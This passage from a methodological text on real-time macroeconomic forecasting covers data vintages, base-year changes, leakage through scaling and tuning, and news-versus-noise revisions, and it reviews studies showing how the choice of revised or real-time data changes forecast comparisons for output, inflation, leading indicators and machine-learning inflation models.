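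Marcellino and Schumacher used the three methods to estimate current and future GDP growth from about a hundred monthly German series. The methods differed little in accuracy, but models using the ragged monthly data generally did better than quarterly models that ignored the most recent months. Keeping the latest figures therefore seems to matter more than how the gaps are filled, though the evidence covers only one country's GDP and leaves out data revisions.

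The study did not test carrying the last value forward or excluding series, two simpler methods that are often combined. Carriero and colleagues carry a series forward by one month if necessary and exclude series with longer delays. Requiring a panel with no gaps can discard recent data. McCracken and Ng's complete panel from the April 2015 file, for example, has 130 series and stops in December 2014.

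### Growth rates and changes of base year

A growth rate is wrong if it mixes vintages from before and after a change of base year, as with the GDP figures for 2012. Suppose an index stood at 110 a year ago on the old base. On the new base, the same month is 100 and the current month is 102. The correct growth rate is 102/100 − 1, or 2 percent. A researcher who divides by the saved value of 110 instead gets 102/110 − 1, or −7.3 percent.

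With twelve-month growth rates, the error lasts for twelve months, until both figures are on the new base. If revisions are calculated as the latest growth rate minus the first, the error produces twelve large revisions in a row with the same sign, or four in quarterly data, and pulls the average revision away from zero. In this example, the revision for the current month is 2 − (−7.3) = 9.3 percentage points.

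The sign of the revisions depends on the series. A later base year lowers the level of a rising price index, so the false growth rates are too low and the revisions are positive. It usually raises the level of real GDP, because statisticians value output at higher prices, so the false growth rates are too high and the revisions are negative.

*Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026), a study of inflation forecasts, shows this pattern. It compares first and latest year-over-year growth rates for US series since 2000. The figures are in percentage points.

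| Series | Average revision | Standard deviation | Largest revision, either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Payroll employment | −0.03 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Consumer spending (PCE) price index | 1.44 | 3.18 | 11.15 |
| Real GDP | −1.76 | 4.51 | 15.13 |

Agyekum and Obese attribute the largest GDP revision to a benchmark update in 2023. Mixed base years more likely explain the revisions to both GDP and the PCE index. An 11-point revision is larger than the PCE inflation rate ever was in this period. The average revisions have the expected signs, and the two series with small revisions did not change base year.

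A rough calculation supports this explanation. US statisticians have changed the base of the PCE index five times since 2000, which would affect 60 of about 315 months. If the error were 7.5 points in each of those months and zero in the rest, the average revision would be 1.4 points and the standard deviation 2.9, close to the figures in the table. The error may affect only the revision table, because the procedure Agyekum and Obese describe for building their predictors would avoid it if they took both months from the same vintage. If it also affected the predictors, their real-time models were trained on incorrect PCE inflation rates for about a fifth of the months.

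A researcher can detect a change of base by dividing each level in a new file by the level for the same month in the previous file. If the ratio is nearly the same for every month and far from one, the base has probably changed. In the example, the ratio is 100/110, or 0.91. Replacing one series with another can cause a similar jump. In April 2020, FRED-MD replaced its trade-weighted dollar index with a new series that joins two indexes after rebasing one of them. The levels within each file are consistent with each other, but a growth rate that combines a level from the March file with one from the April file may be wrong.

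### Leaks through scaling, factors and tuning

If a series grows by 3, 3 and 0 percent in successive months, its mean growth is 2 percent. Subtracting that mean gives 1, 1 and −2, so the first two months look unusually strong. A forecaster at the end of the second month would have calculated a mean of 3 percent and seen two ordinary months. Those months look strong only because the full-sample mean includes the third month, when growth fell.

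McCracken and Ng ran into this problem when they built an index of economic activity by adding up their main factor month by month. Deviations from a full-sample mean sum to zero, so the index had to end at or very near zero whatever the economy was doing, and they judged it unsuitable for monitoring recent changes. In a second version, they subtracted the mean of the data up to each month. This version is good enough for dating past recessions but not for reconstructing past forecasts, because it still uses full-sample standard deviations and factor weights.

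Full-sample scaling makes no difference in some models. In an ordinary regression with a constant, subtracting one fixed number from a predictor and dividing by another changes the coefficients but not the forecast. Scaling does affect factors, because it determines how much each series contributes to them. The monetary base, for example, took extreme values during the financial crisis, which raise its full-sample standard deviation. Dividing by that larger standard deviation shrinks the series' earlier movements and reduces its influence on a factor for 1995. Penalised regressions and neural networks also depend on the scale of their inputs.

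The number of factors can also leak later information into a forecast. When McCracken and Ng applied the same selection rule to progressively longer samples, it chose two factors in early 1970, six in early 1980 and seven or eight towards the end. A replay that uses eight factors from 1970 onwards assumes a structure the data did not yet support. Choosing and extracting the factors afresh at each forecast origin avoids this, but a factor's sign is arbitrary and can flip from one origin to the next. The flip is harmless if the researcher re-estimates the regression with the new factors, whereas joining factors from different origins into one series would create false jumps.

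McCracken and Ng wanted to compare forecasts from FRED-MD and older panels using the same model for every panel. They therefore chose the lags once, using data from 1960 to 2003, and then simulated forecasts from 1970 or 1990 onwards. They chose the lags with the BIC, a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients. This approach is reasonable for comparing panels, though it could slightly favour FRED-MD, whose factors they used to select the lags. Because the earlier forecasts relied on lags chosen with later data, their errors are a less reliable guide to how accurate the model would have been in real time.

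A researcher can tune without this leak by running a smaller replay inside each vintage. The rule for usable pairs still applies, so if a trial forecast uses data up to May 2020, the trial model can learn only from outcomes up to May 2020. Tuning at every origin can be slow, so some researchers may prefer to tune once a year. This makes the settings somewhat out of date but causes no leak, as long as each choice uses only the vintage available when it was made.

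### Choices made with hindsight

Using archived vintages does not remove the researcher's knowledge of later events. Someone designing a test in 2026 knows that housing and credit were important in 2008. The 2006 vintages contain the figures published by then for both, but a forecaster in 2006 might not have included them in the model.

Researchers commonly accept transformation codes chosen with the full sample. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that their codes and list of excluded series use information from after the start of their test, but say that fixing them in advance is standard practice. This is reasonable because the codes mostly reflect lasting features of the data, such as the upward trend in prices, which forecasters knew about in 1999. Choosing new codes at each forecast origin could also change the target from a growth rate to a change in growth, and the errors would then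 not be comparable.

The argument fails if a researcher tries several sets of codes and reports the one with the smallest errors. McCracken and Ng found that the codes affect accuracy, so choosing them this way would amount to tuning on the evaluation sample.

Economists also tolerate a panel of series chosen after the forecast date, because all the models that use it benefit equally. This argument works for comparing two factor models but is weaker for comparing a factor model with an AR(1). The AR(1) uses only past values of the series being forecast, so any hindsight in choosing the other series can help only the factor model.

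Hindsight in the model's design is harder to limit. A method may have become popular because it worked well on data from 1990 to 2010, and testing it again on those years gives it an advantage even if the data vintages are perfect. Researchers accept this partly because the alternative is to wait for new data. Ahmed recommends using an early period to choose the lags, penalties and predictors, then fixing them before the test period begins.

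In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) tested whether disagreement recorded in the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee helps to forecast US growth. With only seventy quarters to forecast, they could have tried different benchmarks and samples until the results looked good. To prevent this, they fixed the measures, benchmarks, penalties, evaluation sample and tests in dated records before producing any forecasts. They reported every planned test, including one that failed, and labelled the analyses they added later.

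Ortiz and Rodrigo were also cautious about release dates, using only minutes of meetings held in the previous quarter even though the committee publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting. Dated records prevent researchers from choosing a design after seeing their own results, but not from drawing on what they already knew about the years from 2008 to 2026. A complete safeguard therefore requires recording the forecasts before the outcomes exist.

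## Choosing which release to train on and which to score against

Even if every figure comes from the right archived file, a researcher can estimate a model on one kind of data and forecast from another. Researchers usually estimate the model on the whole vintage, which mixes revised and unrevised figures, and then forecast from the newest ones. The coefficients then describe mostly revised data, while the forecast depends on unrevised data. Clements and Galvão quote the economists Kundan Kishor and Evan Koenig, who liken this to building a cider press and feeding it oranges.

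At the end of the replay, the researcher must also choose which published figure, called the actual, to score the forecast against. This can be the first release, a later one or the latest, and the choice can change how accurate a model appears.

### Training on figures as they stood at the time

Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting*, propose a different training set, which they call real-time-vintage data. Each row contains the predictors as they stood at that row's date and the first release of the outcome.

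Suppose that on 5 September 2025, the day BLS first published August's job gain, a forecaster estimates how each month's gain depends on the previous month's. The table shows the last four training pairs under each approach. Each pair gives the previous month's gain and then the outcome, in thousands of jobs.

| Outcome month | Newest vintage | Figures as they stood |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 158 → 19 | 177 → 139 |
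| June 2025 | 19 → −13 | 139 → 147 |
| July 2025 | −13 → 79 | 147 → 73 |
| August 2025 | 79 → 22 | 73 → 22 |

The September forecast will start from August's first-release figure of 22. The four predictors in the right-hand column are also first releases, and BLS had already revised all four in the newest vintage.

The argument for using early figures as predictors is that forecasters have only early figures when they make the forecast. GDP growth may relate differently to the first estimate of employment growth than to the estimate published five years later, and only its relation to the first estimate is useful in real time.

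Koenig and colleagues recommend using first releases as outcomes in estimation, even for a forecaster who wants to predict the revised figure. They assume that the first release is efficient, meaning that nothing known on the day of publication helps to predict its revisions. A revised outcome is then the first release plus a revision that the predictors cannot explain, which makes the coefficient estimates less precise but does not bias them. They acknowledge that tests do not always support the efficiency assumption, but defend it partly by noting that people rarely try to second-guess official figures on the day they come out.

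They tested the method on US GDP growth, forecasting it from the same quarter's monthly figures for employment, industrial production and retail sales. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts with a root mean squared error of about 1.5 percentage points since 1990. The same model was less accurate when they estimated it on the newest vintage at each forecast origin.

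The drawback is that every training row needs its own vintage. With FRED-MD, a forecast made at the end of 2004 could use only 65 monthly files, even though the December 2004 file alone covers about 550 months. The Philadelphia Fed's longer archive helps with the main aggregates but not with a panel of a hundred series.

### How noise and news change the best coefficient

The harm from the usual practice depends on the kind of revision. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, describe two extremes. If revisions are noise, the first release equals the truth plus a measurement error unrelated to the truth. Later releases remove the error, for example by using a larger sample. If revisions are news, the truth equals the first release plus later information unrelated to that release, so the first release is already the best forecast of the final figure.

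Take a series with mean zero and variance 1 that follows

y(t + 1) = 0.8 y(t) + u(t + 1).

The shock u has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A forecaster who could see the true y(t) would multiply it by 0.8 and have a mean squared error of 0.36.

Now suppose revisions are noise, so the forecaster sees y(t) + e(t), where the error e has variance 0.25. The best coefficient is the covariance between the first release and next period's truth, divided by the variance of the first release:

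0.8 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.64.

The coefficient falls because a fifth of the variance in the first release is error. A high first-release figure is partly error, so the forecast should respond to it less.

With the coefficient 0.8, the forecast error is u − 0.8e, with mean square 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52. With 0.64, the forecast error is u + 0.16y − 0.64e, with mean square 0.36 + 0.0256 + 0.1024 = 0.488. The smaller coefficient lowers the root mean squared error by about 3 percent. Most of the loss of accuracy from the noise remains, because no coefficient can separate the true value from the noise in a single figure.

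A regression on a long, mostly revised vintage gives a coefficient close to 0.8. A regression that uses first releases as predictors gives 0.64, without the researcher needing to know the size of the noise. A second predictor can improve the forecast further. If the next release always gives the true value, the forecaster also knows last period's true value, and the regression puts a weight of 0.47 on the latest first release and 0.26 on last period's true value. The mean squared error falls to 0.454.

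Kishor and Koenig's own method gives the same forecast in this example. It estimates the model on revised data only, then replaces the newest figure with an estimate of its revised value. In practice, this requires modelling the revisions as well as the series. Clements and Galvão report that such methods have not beaten real-time-vintage training for US output growth and inflation. In their simulations, even the model that had generated the data needed a fairly large sample to beat simpler ones.

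If revisions are news, the first release needs no such correction. If the variance of the truth is still 1 and the later information has variance 0.25, the first release has variance 0.75. Its covariance with next period's truth is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the coefficient is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. This is the same as for the true series because the first release lacks some information but contains no error to discount.

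| | Noise | News |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first release | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Best coefficient on the first release | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared error with 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Lowest mean squared error | 0.488 | 0.52 |
| Slope of the revision on the first release | −0.20 | 0 |
| Slope of the revision on the true value | 0 | 0.25 |

Clements and Galvão point out that this result for news holds only for a model with one lag. With more lags, the best coefficients on early figures generally differ from those of the true series.

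Koenig and colleagues show that when a model includes other predictors, training on the newest vintage can mislead even if every revision is news. Suppose the first release of employment growth is useless for forecasting GDP, but a later business census tends to revise both series in the same direction. The revised figures are then correlated, so the regression gives employment a positive coefficient, although the right coefficient for real-time forecasting is zero. This may be why Clements and Galvão expect larger gains from real-time-vintage training in models with explanatory variables than in pure autoregressions. They also expect larger gains when the estimation sample is short, the series is persistent and revisions are news.

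The choice of training data also affects a forecast's stated uncertainty. On revised data, the residuals in the example have variance 0.36. If revisions are noise and the aim is to predict the next first release, a forecast with the coefficient 0.8 has an error variance of 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.77. Assuming normal errors, a nominal 95 percent interval based on the residual variance would contain the outcome only about 82 percent of the time. If revisions are news, the error variance is 0.27 and the interval is too wide. Clements and Galvão report the same pattern in general, and find that training on real-time vintages gives intervals of the right width.

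### Testing which kind of revision a series has

The last two rows of the table are the basis of the usual tests. The researcher regresses the revision, meaning the later figure minus the first release, on each of the two figures in turn:

revision = α + β × first release + error,

revision = α + β × later figure + error.

β is zero in the first regression if revisions are news, and in the second if they are noise. In the noise example, the first slope is −0.2, so a first release 2 points above average is later revised down by 0.4 points on average. If the data reject both hypotheses, the revisions mix news and noise or follow some other pattern. If the data reject neither, the sample is insufficient to distinguish news from noise.

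Mankiw and Shapiro ran tests of this kind on successive estimates of US gross national product (GNP) from late 1975 to the end of 1982. The revisions were large. When the estimate published 15 days after a quarter showed zero real growth, the 80 percent range for the final figure ran from −2.8 to +2.8 percent at an annual rate. But early estimates, interest rates and share prices did not help predict the total revisions, and growth varied more in later estimates than in early ones, as it should if revisions are news. Only the small revision between the estimates published 45 and 75 days after the quarter was predictable.

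This is fair evidence that GNP revisions were mostly news, but it comes from only 29 quarters, and Mankiw and Shapiro warn that such a small sample weakens the tests. They also used series with constant definitions, so their result doesn't show whether benchmark revisions that change the definition of GNP are news too.

Other series behave differently. Clements and Galvão cite a test of 25 US variables from 1970 to 2007, in which revisions looked like news for nine variables, looked like noise for seven, and did not clearly fit either label for the other nine. Researchers therefore have to test each series, and the result can depend on which two releases they compare. The result also matters later because predictable revisions affect tests of whether one model is significantly more accurate than another.

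### Choosing the actual

The crude forecast of about 150,000 new jobs for August 2025 shows how much can depend on the actual.

| Actual | August 2025, thousands | Size of the miss | Case for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 22 | 128 | Same definitions as the forecaster's data, and available soonest | Rests on incomplete returns |
| Six months after first release | −70 | 220 | Same waiting time for every figure | May fall before or after a major revision |
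| Last figure before a benchmark | −26 | 176 | Most revised figure under the old definitions | Uneven waiting times |
| Latest vintage | −70 | 220 | Uses the most source data | Definitions may have changed, and the figure can change again |

About a quarter of the components of the first GDP estimate rest on extrapolated trends, according to Clements and Galvão, and 13 percent still do at the third estimate. A forecaster who does well against the first release may partly be good at predicting how statisticians fill in the missing data. That skill is valuable to someone who trades on the day of the release, but less so to a central bank that wants to know the state of the economy.

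A fixed delay gives later source data time to arrive, but figures of the same age can have gone through different amounts of revision. Six months after its first release, the job gain for April 2025 was still 158,000, which predated the benchmark revision of February 2026. The August figure already included that revision six months after its own first release. US GDP has the same problem. The first annual revision of a year's figures usually comes at the end of the following July, about six months after the first release for the fourth quarter and fifteen months after the first release for the first quarter.

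Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, argues for scoring forecasts against the last figure published before a benchmark revision. Someone forecasting GDP growth in 1994 was predicting a measure that valued output at fixed base-year prices. In early 1996, US statisticians switched to chain weighting, which updates the prices continually, and revised the whole history. Scoring the 1994 forecast against the new series would penalise the forecaster for not predicting a change of method. Similarly, nobody forecasting in 1971 could have allowed for the inclusion of intellectual property products in GDP from 2013.

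The drawback of keeping definitions consistent is that some figures have been revised for much longer than others. In Croushore's list of dates, the August 2023 figures serve as actuals for every quarter from 2018 Q2 to 2023 Q2. The figure for the oldest quarter had been through five years of revisions, and the figure for the newest about a month.

The case for the latest vintage depends on later figures being closer to the truth, which is plausible when a revision adds source data but less so when it changes a definition. Croushore finds no single right choice. In the 2026 version of *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, he lists well-known studies that use the first release, the third release, the first annual revision, the last figure before a benchmark and the latest vintage.

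### Accuracy against five different actuals

Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, scored one set of forecasts against five versions of the actual data. The forecasts came from the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly survey of private economists. Stark compared them with forecasts from an autoregression that he re-estimated every quarter on the latest 60 quarters of the vintage available at the time. The table gives his results for forecasts of the current quarter from 1985 to 2007. Errors are in percentage points at an annual rate, and each ratio is the survey's RMSFE divided by the autoregression's.

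| Actual | Output growth, RMSFE | Output growth, ratio | Inflation, RMSFE | Inflation, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 1.40 | 0.806 | 0.86 | 0.793 |
| One quarter later | 1.68 | 0.878 | 0.86 | 0.778 |
| Five quarters later | 1.84 | 0.860 | 0.86 | 0.798 |
| Nine quarters later | 1.87 | 0.878 | 0.84 | 0.820 |
| Second-quarter 2010 vintage | 1.92 | 0.911 | 0.83 | 0.809 |

For output growth, the survey's error is 37 percent larger against the latest vintage than against the first release, and its lead over the autoregression shrinks from 19 percent to 9 percent. For inflation, it barely matters which vintage the forecasts are scored against. For consumer spending, Stark found that errors generally fell when forecasts were scored against later figures.

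Much of the rise in the output ratio is arithmetic, because a revision that neither forecaster could predict adds about the same amount to both mean squared errors and so pushes their ratio towards one. Squaring the figures in the table gives the survey a mean squared error of 1.96 against the first release and 3.69 against the latest vintage, and the implied figures for the autoregression are 3.02 and 4.44. If the autoregression's mean squared error had risen by as much as the survey's, the output ratio would have reached 0.88. It reached 0.91, so the survey also lost some of its advantage in accuracy, though the gap between the two mean squared errors shows no steady trend across the five actuals.

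Stark concludes that revisions affect measured accuracy far more than they affect the ranking of forecasts. This is fair when one forecast is clearly ahead, but less reliable when forecasts are close. For output growth four quarters ahead, the ratio is 0.981 against the first release and 1.020 against the latest vintage, so the ranking reverses. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a study that reported only the ranking would reach opposite conclusions depending on which release it used.

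In *ForeComp*, a software package for comparing forecasts, Shin and Schor (2026) repeated these calculations for output growth. Their ratios match Stark's almost exactly for the first four sets of actuals. The ratios for the fifth set differ slightly because Shin and Schor's latest vintage includes revisions made after Stark's.

### When the actual decides whether a correction works

In Croushore's 2025 study, the conclusion depends on which release the forecasts are scored against. He took the survey's forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP from 1971 to 2023 and asked whether a researcher could have improved them by correcting their bias. The average error was 0.05 percentage points against the third release of GDP, the earliest for which profits figures are always available, but 1.2 points against the latest vintage, which is large for a share that ranged from about 4 to 12 percent.

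In each quarter, Croushore averaged the survey's errors over the previous five or ten years and added the average to the new forecast. The table gives the RMSFE of the corrected forecasts divided by that of the originals.

| Past errors measured against | Corrected forecasts scored against | Five-year average | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest vintage at each date | Third release | 1.390 | 1.333 |
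| Third releases | Third release | 1.048 | 1.033 |
| Newest vintage at each date | Latest vintage | 1.018 | 0.934 |

In the first row, the two choices conflict. The researcher measures a large bias against revised figures, adds it to the forecast, and then scores the result against an early figure, against which the original forecasts show almost no bias. The corrected forecasts are at least a third less accurate than the originals. Measuring past errors against third releases removes most of this loss of accuracy, but the corrected forecasts are still no better than the originals.

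The correction helped significantly only against the latest vintage, lowering the RMSFE by 6.6 percent with the ten-year average. Smaller versions also helped significantly against that vintage, but none did against the third release. Croushore suggests that early profits figures may be poor forecasts of later ones. If so, the correction partly predicts how statisticians will revise the profits data, as well as fixing forecasters' mistakes.

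In the 2026 version, Croushore applies the method to forecasts of inflation over the coming year. The average error is at most 0.14 percentage points against any of six versions of the actual data and never differs significantly from zero. The best correction lowers the RMSFE by 6 percent when forecasts are scored against first releases, but none of the gains is statistically significant.

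## How much real-time data change forecast comparisons

Researchers measure the effect of data revisions by running the same forecast comparison with real-time data and again with revised data, keeping everything else the same. Economists have long disagreed about the results. According to Stark and Croushore's *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001), Rosanne Cole found in 1969 that forecast errors doubled when models used preliminary instead of revised data, while Trivellato and Rettore found a much smaller effect in 1986.

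### The same model on two sets of data

Stark and Croushore forecast US output growth and inflation using autoregressions with four quarterly lags. Their first forecast origin was November 1965, and they re-estimated the models every quarter on an expanding window until 1999. They did this once with the data vintage available in each quarter and once with the August 1999 vintage, and scored both sets of forecasts against the August 1999 figures. The table gives RMSFEs in percentage points at an annual rate.

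| Forecast | Quarters ahead | Real-time data | Revised data | Real-time error larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1 | 3.59 | 3.62 | −1% |
| Output growth | 2 | 3.72 | 3.73 | 0% |
| Output growth | 4 | 3.76 | 3.74 | 1% |
| Inflation | 1 | 1.54 | 1.35 | 14% |
| Inflation | 2 | 1.98 | 1.83 | 8% |
| Inflation | 4 | 2.73 | 2.55 | 7% |

Stark and Croushore had expected revised data to give smaller errors for both series, and the result for output surprised them. They attribute the greater sensitivity of inflation forecasts mainly to persistence, since inflation depends strongly on its recent past. In an AR(1) model with coefficient φ, revising the latest figure by one percentage point moves the forecast by φ points, and φ is large for inflation but small for output growth.

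They also forecast each quarter many times, using the same sample dates but a different data vintage each time. Their forecasts of output growth for the last quarter of 1975 ranged from 4.9 to 10.7 percent. On average, the range of forecasts for a quarter was 62 percent as wide as the range of published figures for output growth, and 88 percent as wide for inflation.

In that exercise they chose the number of lags with the Akaike criterion (AIC), which penalises extra lags less than the BIC does. With the BIC, the averages fall to 48 and 75 percent, because a shorter model uses fewer figures that can be revised. The AIC also sometimes picked a different number of lags for real-time and revised data, a problem the BIC largely avoided. A researcher who uses the AIC on revised data may therefore choose a model that no forecaster would have chosen at the time.

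The difference for output growth is near zero overall but large over shorter periods. For one-quarter forecasts from 1970 to 1974, the real-time error was 10 percent smaller than the revised-data error (4.39 against 4.86). From 1975 to 1979 it was 10 percent larger (4.70 against 4.28). These differences roughly cancel over 34 years, but economists have often tested new models on only five years of forecasts. For inflation, revised data gave smaller errors in every subperiod, and in the late 1970s the real-time error was 31 percent larger.

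For output growth from 1995 to 1999, the two errors were close, at 1.57 and 1.50. Stark and Croushore explain that statisticians had not yet revised the data for those years much. A small difference in the newest part of a sample is therefore weak evidence that revisions don't matter there.

Frank Forecaster, an invented analyst, reads that a published model had RMSFEs of 4.85 for output growth and 1.90 for inflation in the late 1970s. He estimates an autoregression on the August 1999 vintage, gets 4.36 and 1.53, and concludes that his model is better. But the published figures came from the same autoregression, run in real time and scored against the last figures before a benchmark revision. The difference in data alone lowered the RMSFE by about 10% for output growth and 19% for inflation. Researchers should therefore never compare a model tested on revised data with forecasts that people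 made at the time, such as those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

### Leading indicators

Frank's mistake is to give one model better data than the other. A more common design gives both models the same revised vintage, which is fair only if the revisions help both equally. The classic case where they might not is the index of leading indicators, which combines series that tend to turn before the economy does, such as building permits, new orders and share prices. Its compilers revise the figures and chose the components after seeing which ones had worked, so today's index benefits from hindsight in a way that an autoregression does not.

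Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested the index as it stood at each forecast date. With revised data from the 1970s and 1980s, the index substantially improved forecasts of industrial production. With the data available at the time, the improvement disappeared, and a simple autoregression was often the most accurate model.

Robertson and Tallman (1998), in *Data vintages and measuring forecast model performance*, also found that the index added nothing to an autoregression for industrial production in real time, but that it might help forecast real GDP. They argue that, at least at short horizons, the choice of vintage can change both the size of a model's advantage and the conclusion about which model forecasts better.

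With newer data, the result for industrial production reversed. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) used monthly vintages from January 1989 to May 2009 and re-estimated each model on the latest ten years of data. They forecast industrial production and the coincident index, which combines production with payrolls, income and sales. The table shows RMSFE ratios for the leading index against an autoregression, converted from the mean squared errors they report. All forecasts are compared with the May 2009 figures.

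| Target | Months ahead | All data real-time | Leading index real-time, past output revised | All data revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Industrial production | 3 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Industrial production | 6 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Coincident index | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Coincident index | 3 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Coincident index | 6 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

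The leading index forecasts industrial production more accurately than the autoregression on both real-time and revised data. When forecasting the coincident index, the leading index is less accurate than the autoregression in real time at three and six months, but more accurate on revised data. This is probably because revisions to the coincident index are larger relative to its movements. The correlation between first-release and final monthly growth is only 0.55 for the coincident index, compared with 0.85 for industrial production.

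The middle column mixes vintages as Diebold and Rudebusch did. They took the leading index from each date's vintage but past industrial production from the final one, so the autoregression used revisions that no forecaster had seen. The published version of the study, *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), calls this mixture "popular but unrealistic". The mixture shrinks the index's advantage for industrial production at three and six months. But the index still improves the forecasts in that column, so the mixture alone can't explain why Diebold and Rudebusch found no gain. Heij and colleagues suggest that smaller revisions to industrial production since 1989 explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

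Using revised instead of real-time data can reverse the ranking of two methods even when both use the same ten indicators. Heij and colleagues compared the official leading index with a model that summarizes its indicators in up to three factors. For forecasts of the coincident index three months ahead, the factor model had a ratio of 0.94 in real time, clearly better than the leading index at 1.03. On revised data, the leading index was slightly better, at 0.95 against 0.97. For this target, the leading index beat the autoregression only when the models used vintages from about five years or more after each forecast origin.

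### Predictive power that comes from later information

The output gap is the difference between output and its trend. Many economists expect inflation to rise when output is above trend, so the gap is a natural predictor of inflation. But economists can't observe the trend directly, so they have to estimate it, and each new quarter of data changes their estimates for past quarters.

Orphanides and van Norden (2004), in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, estimated the US output gap with twelve methods. The real-time and final estimates had opposite signs in 28 to 61 percent of quarters, depending on the method.

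They then forecast four-quarter consumer price inflation from 1969 to 2002. Each model regresses inflation on its own past and one of the gaps. One benchmark uses only past inflation, and the other adds output growth, which needs no estimate of the trend. Because CPI revisions are small, they used a single CPI vintage throughout. Differences between the runs therefore come only from the output data.

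The table gives RMSFE ratios for five of the methods, calculated from the reported mean squared errors. In all columns, the models' lags are reselected each quarter.

| Gap method | Against past inflation, final data | Against past inflation, real-time | Against output growth, final data | Against output growth, real-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
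| Band-pass filter | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Structural vector autoregression | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| Kuttner's trend and inflation model | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Eleven of the twelve output gap measures improve on forecasts from past inflation alone when final data are used, and eleven do so with real-time data, though mostly by less. Seven of the twelve beat the benchmark that includes output growth on final data, but none does in real time. Part of this change comes from the benchmark itself, whose root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) is 8 percent lower with real-time output data than with final data. Revised data can therefore also understate how well a model would have forecast in real time.

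Orphanides and van Norden's headline comparison shows a larger deterioration than real-time data alone produced because it also changes how lags are chosen. They fixed the number of lags using the full sample in the final-data run, but chose it again each quarter in the real-time run. Choosing the lags each quarter raised the mean squared error by an average of 16 percent across the gap models and benchmarks. Switching to real-time data then added 5 percent on average, with effects on individual gap models ranging from a 14 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. When a study changes its lag selection along with its data, the measured effect of revisions will include errors that come from choosing a model in real time.

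Revisions to GDP itself are also only part of the problem. For five of the methods, Orphanides and van Norden recalculated the gap from final GDP data, using only the quarters up to each date but estimating the filter's coefficients on the full sample. With fixed lags, the RMSFE ratios against past inflation rose from 0.86–0.95 to 0.90–1.02. Researchers without vintages can therefore avoid much of the distortion by re-estimating the trend at every forecast origin.

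The results also differ between periods. From 1984 to 2002, all twelve output gaps gave more accurate inflation forecasts than past inflation alone with final data, but only the band-pass filter gap did with real-time data. Inflation was lower and steadier in these years, so they had little weight in the full-sample averages.

Earlier studies found that macroeconomic data help predict returns on US Treasury bonds, even after accounting for current yields. Ghysels, Horan and Moench (2018), in *Forecasting through the Rearview Mirror*, show that this predictive power is substantially lower with the data that investors had at the time. In an earlier staff report, Ghysels and colleagues attribute much of the predictive information to revisions and publication delays.

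*Forecasting through the Rear-View Mirror* (2014), another version of the study, gives part of the reason. Bond prices react when an agency revises its data for earlier months. Suppose that in August BLS revises June's job gain down and bond prices rise on the news. In a revised data set, the weak June figure appears to have predicted August's high return, although investors learned of it only in August. More accurate data would not have helped an investor, because the revised June figure contains part of the news that moved the price.

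### Inflation models with many predictors

Researchers now often compare machine-learning models with simple benchmarks on revised data. Agyekum and Obese tested whether this makes the newer models look better than they would in real time. They forecast year-over-year US inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead with eight models, once using ALFRED vintages and once using current figures. They re-estimated every model each month on an expanding window and scored both sets of forecasts against the same revised CPI.

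Two of the models use only current inflation, and a third adds unemployment. The other five use nine predictors, including payrolls, GDP and the consumer spending (PCE) price index. The table shows the real-time RMSFE minus the revised-data RMSFE, in percentage points, followed by both RMSFEs at 12 months.

| Model | Gap, 3 months | Gap, 6 months | Gap, 12 months | Real-time RMSFE, 12 months | Revised-data RMSFE, 12 months |
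|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| AR(1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Phillips curve (inflation and unemployment) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Linear regression, nine predictors | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 2.17 | 1.78 |
| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| Random forest | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
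| Gradient boosting | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| Support vector regression | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.68 | 1.67 |

Agyekum and Obese conclude that revised data do not give a substantially misleading picture of the models' relative accuracy. That is clearly true of the first three models, but at 12 months, two of the five larger models beat the Phillips curve on revised data and lose to it in real time. The linear regression's RMSFE ratio against the Phillips curve rises from 0.92 on revised data to 1.12 in real time, and the elastic net's rises from 0.91 to 1.03.

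Only one difference between real-time and revised errors is statistically significant, and Agyekum and Obese dismiss it as a numerical fault. The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 dominates the sample, so these results are weak evidence about whether the differences are real. Agyekum and Obese report 204 to 208 forecasts for each horizon, but there may be fewer, because they mention only about 150 re-estimation steps when they describe a later calculation.

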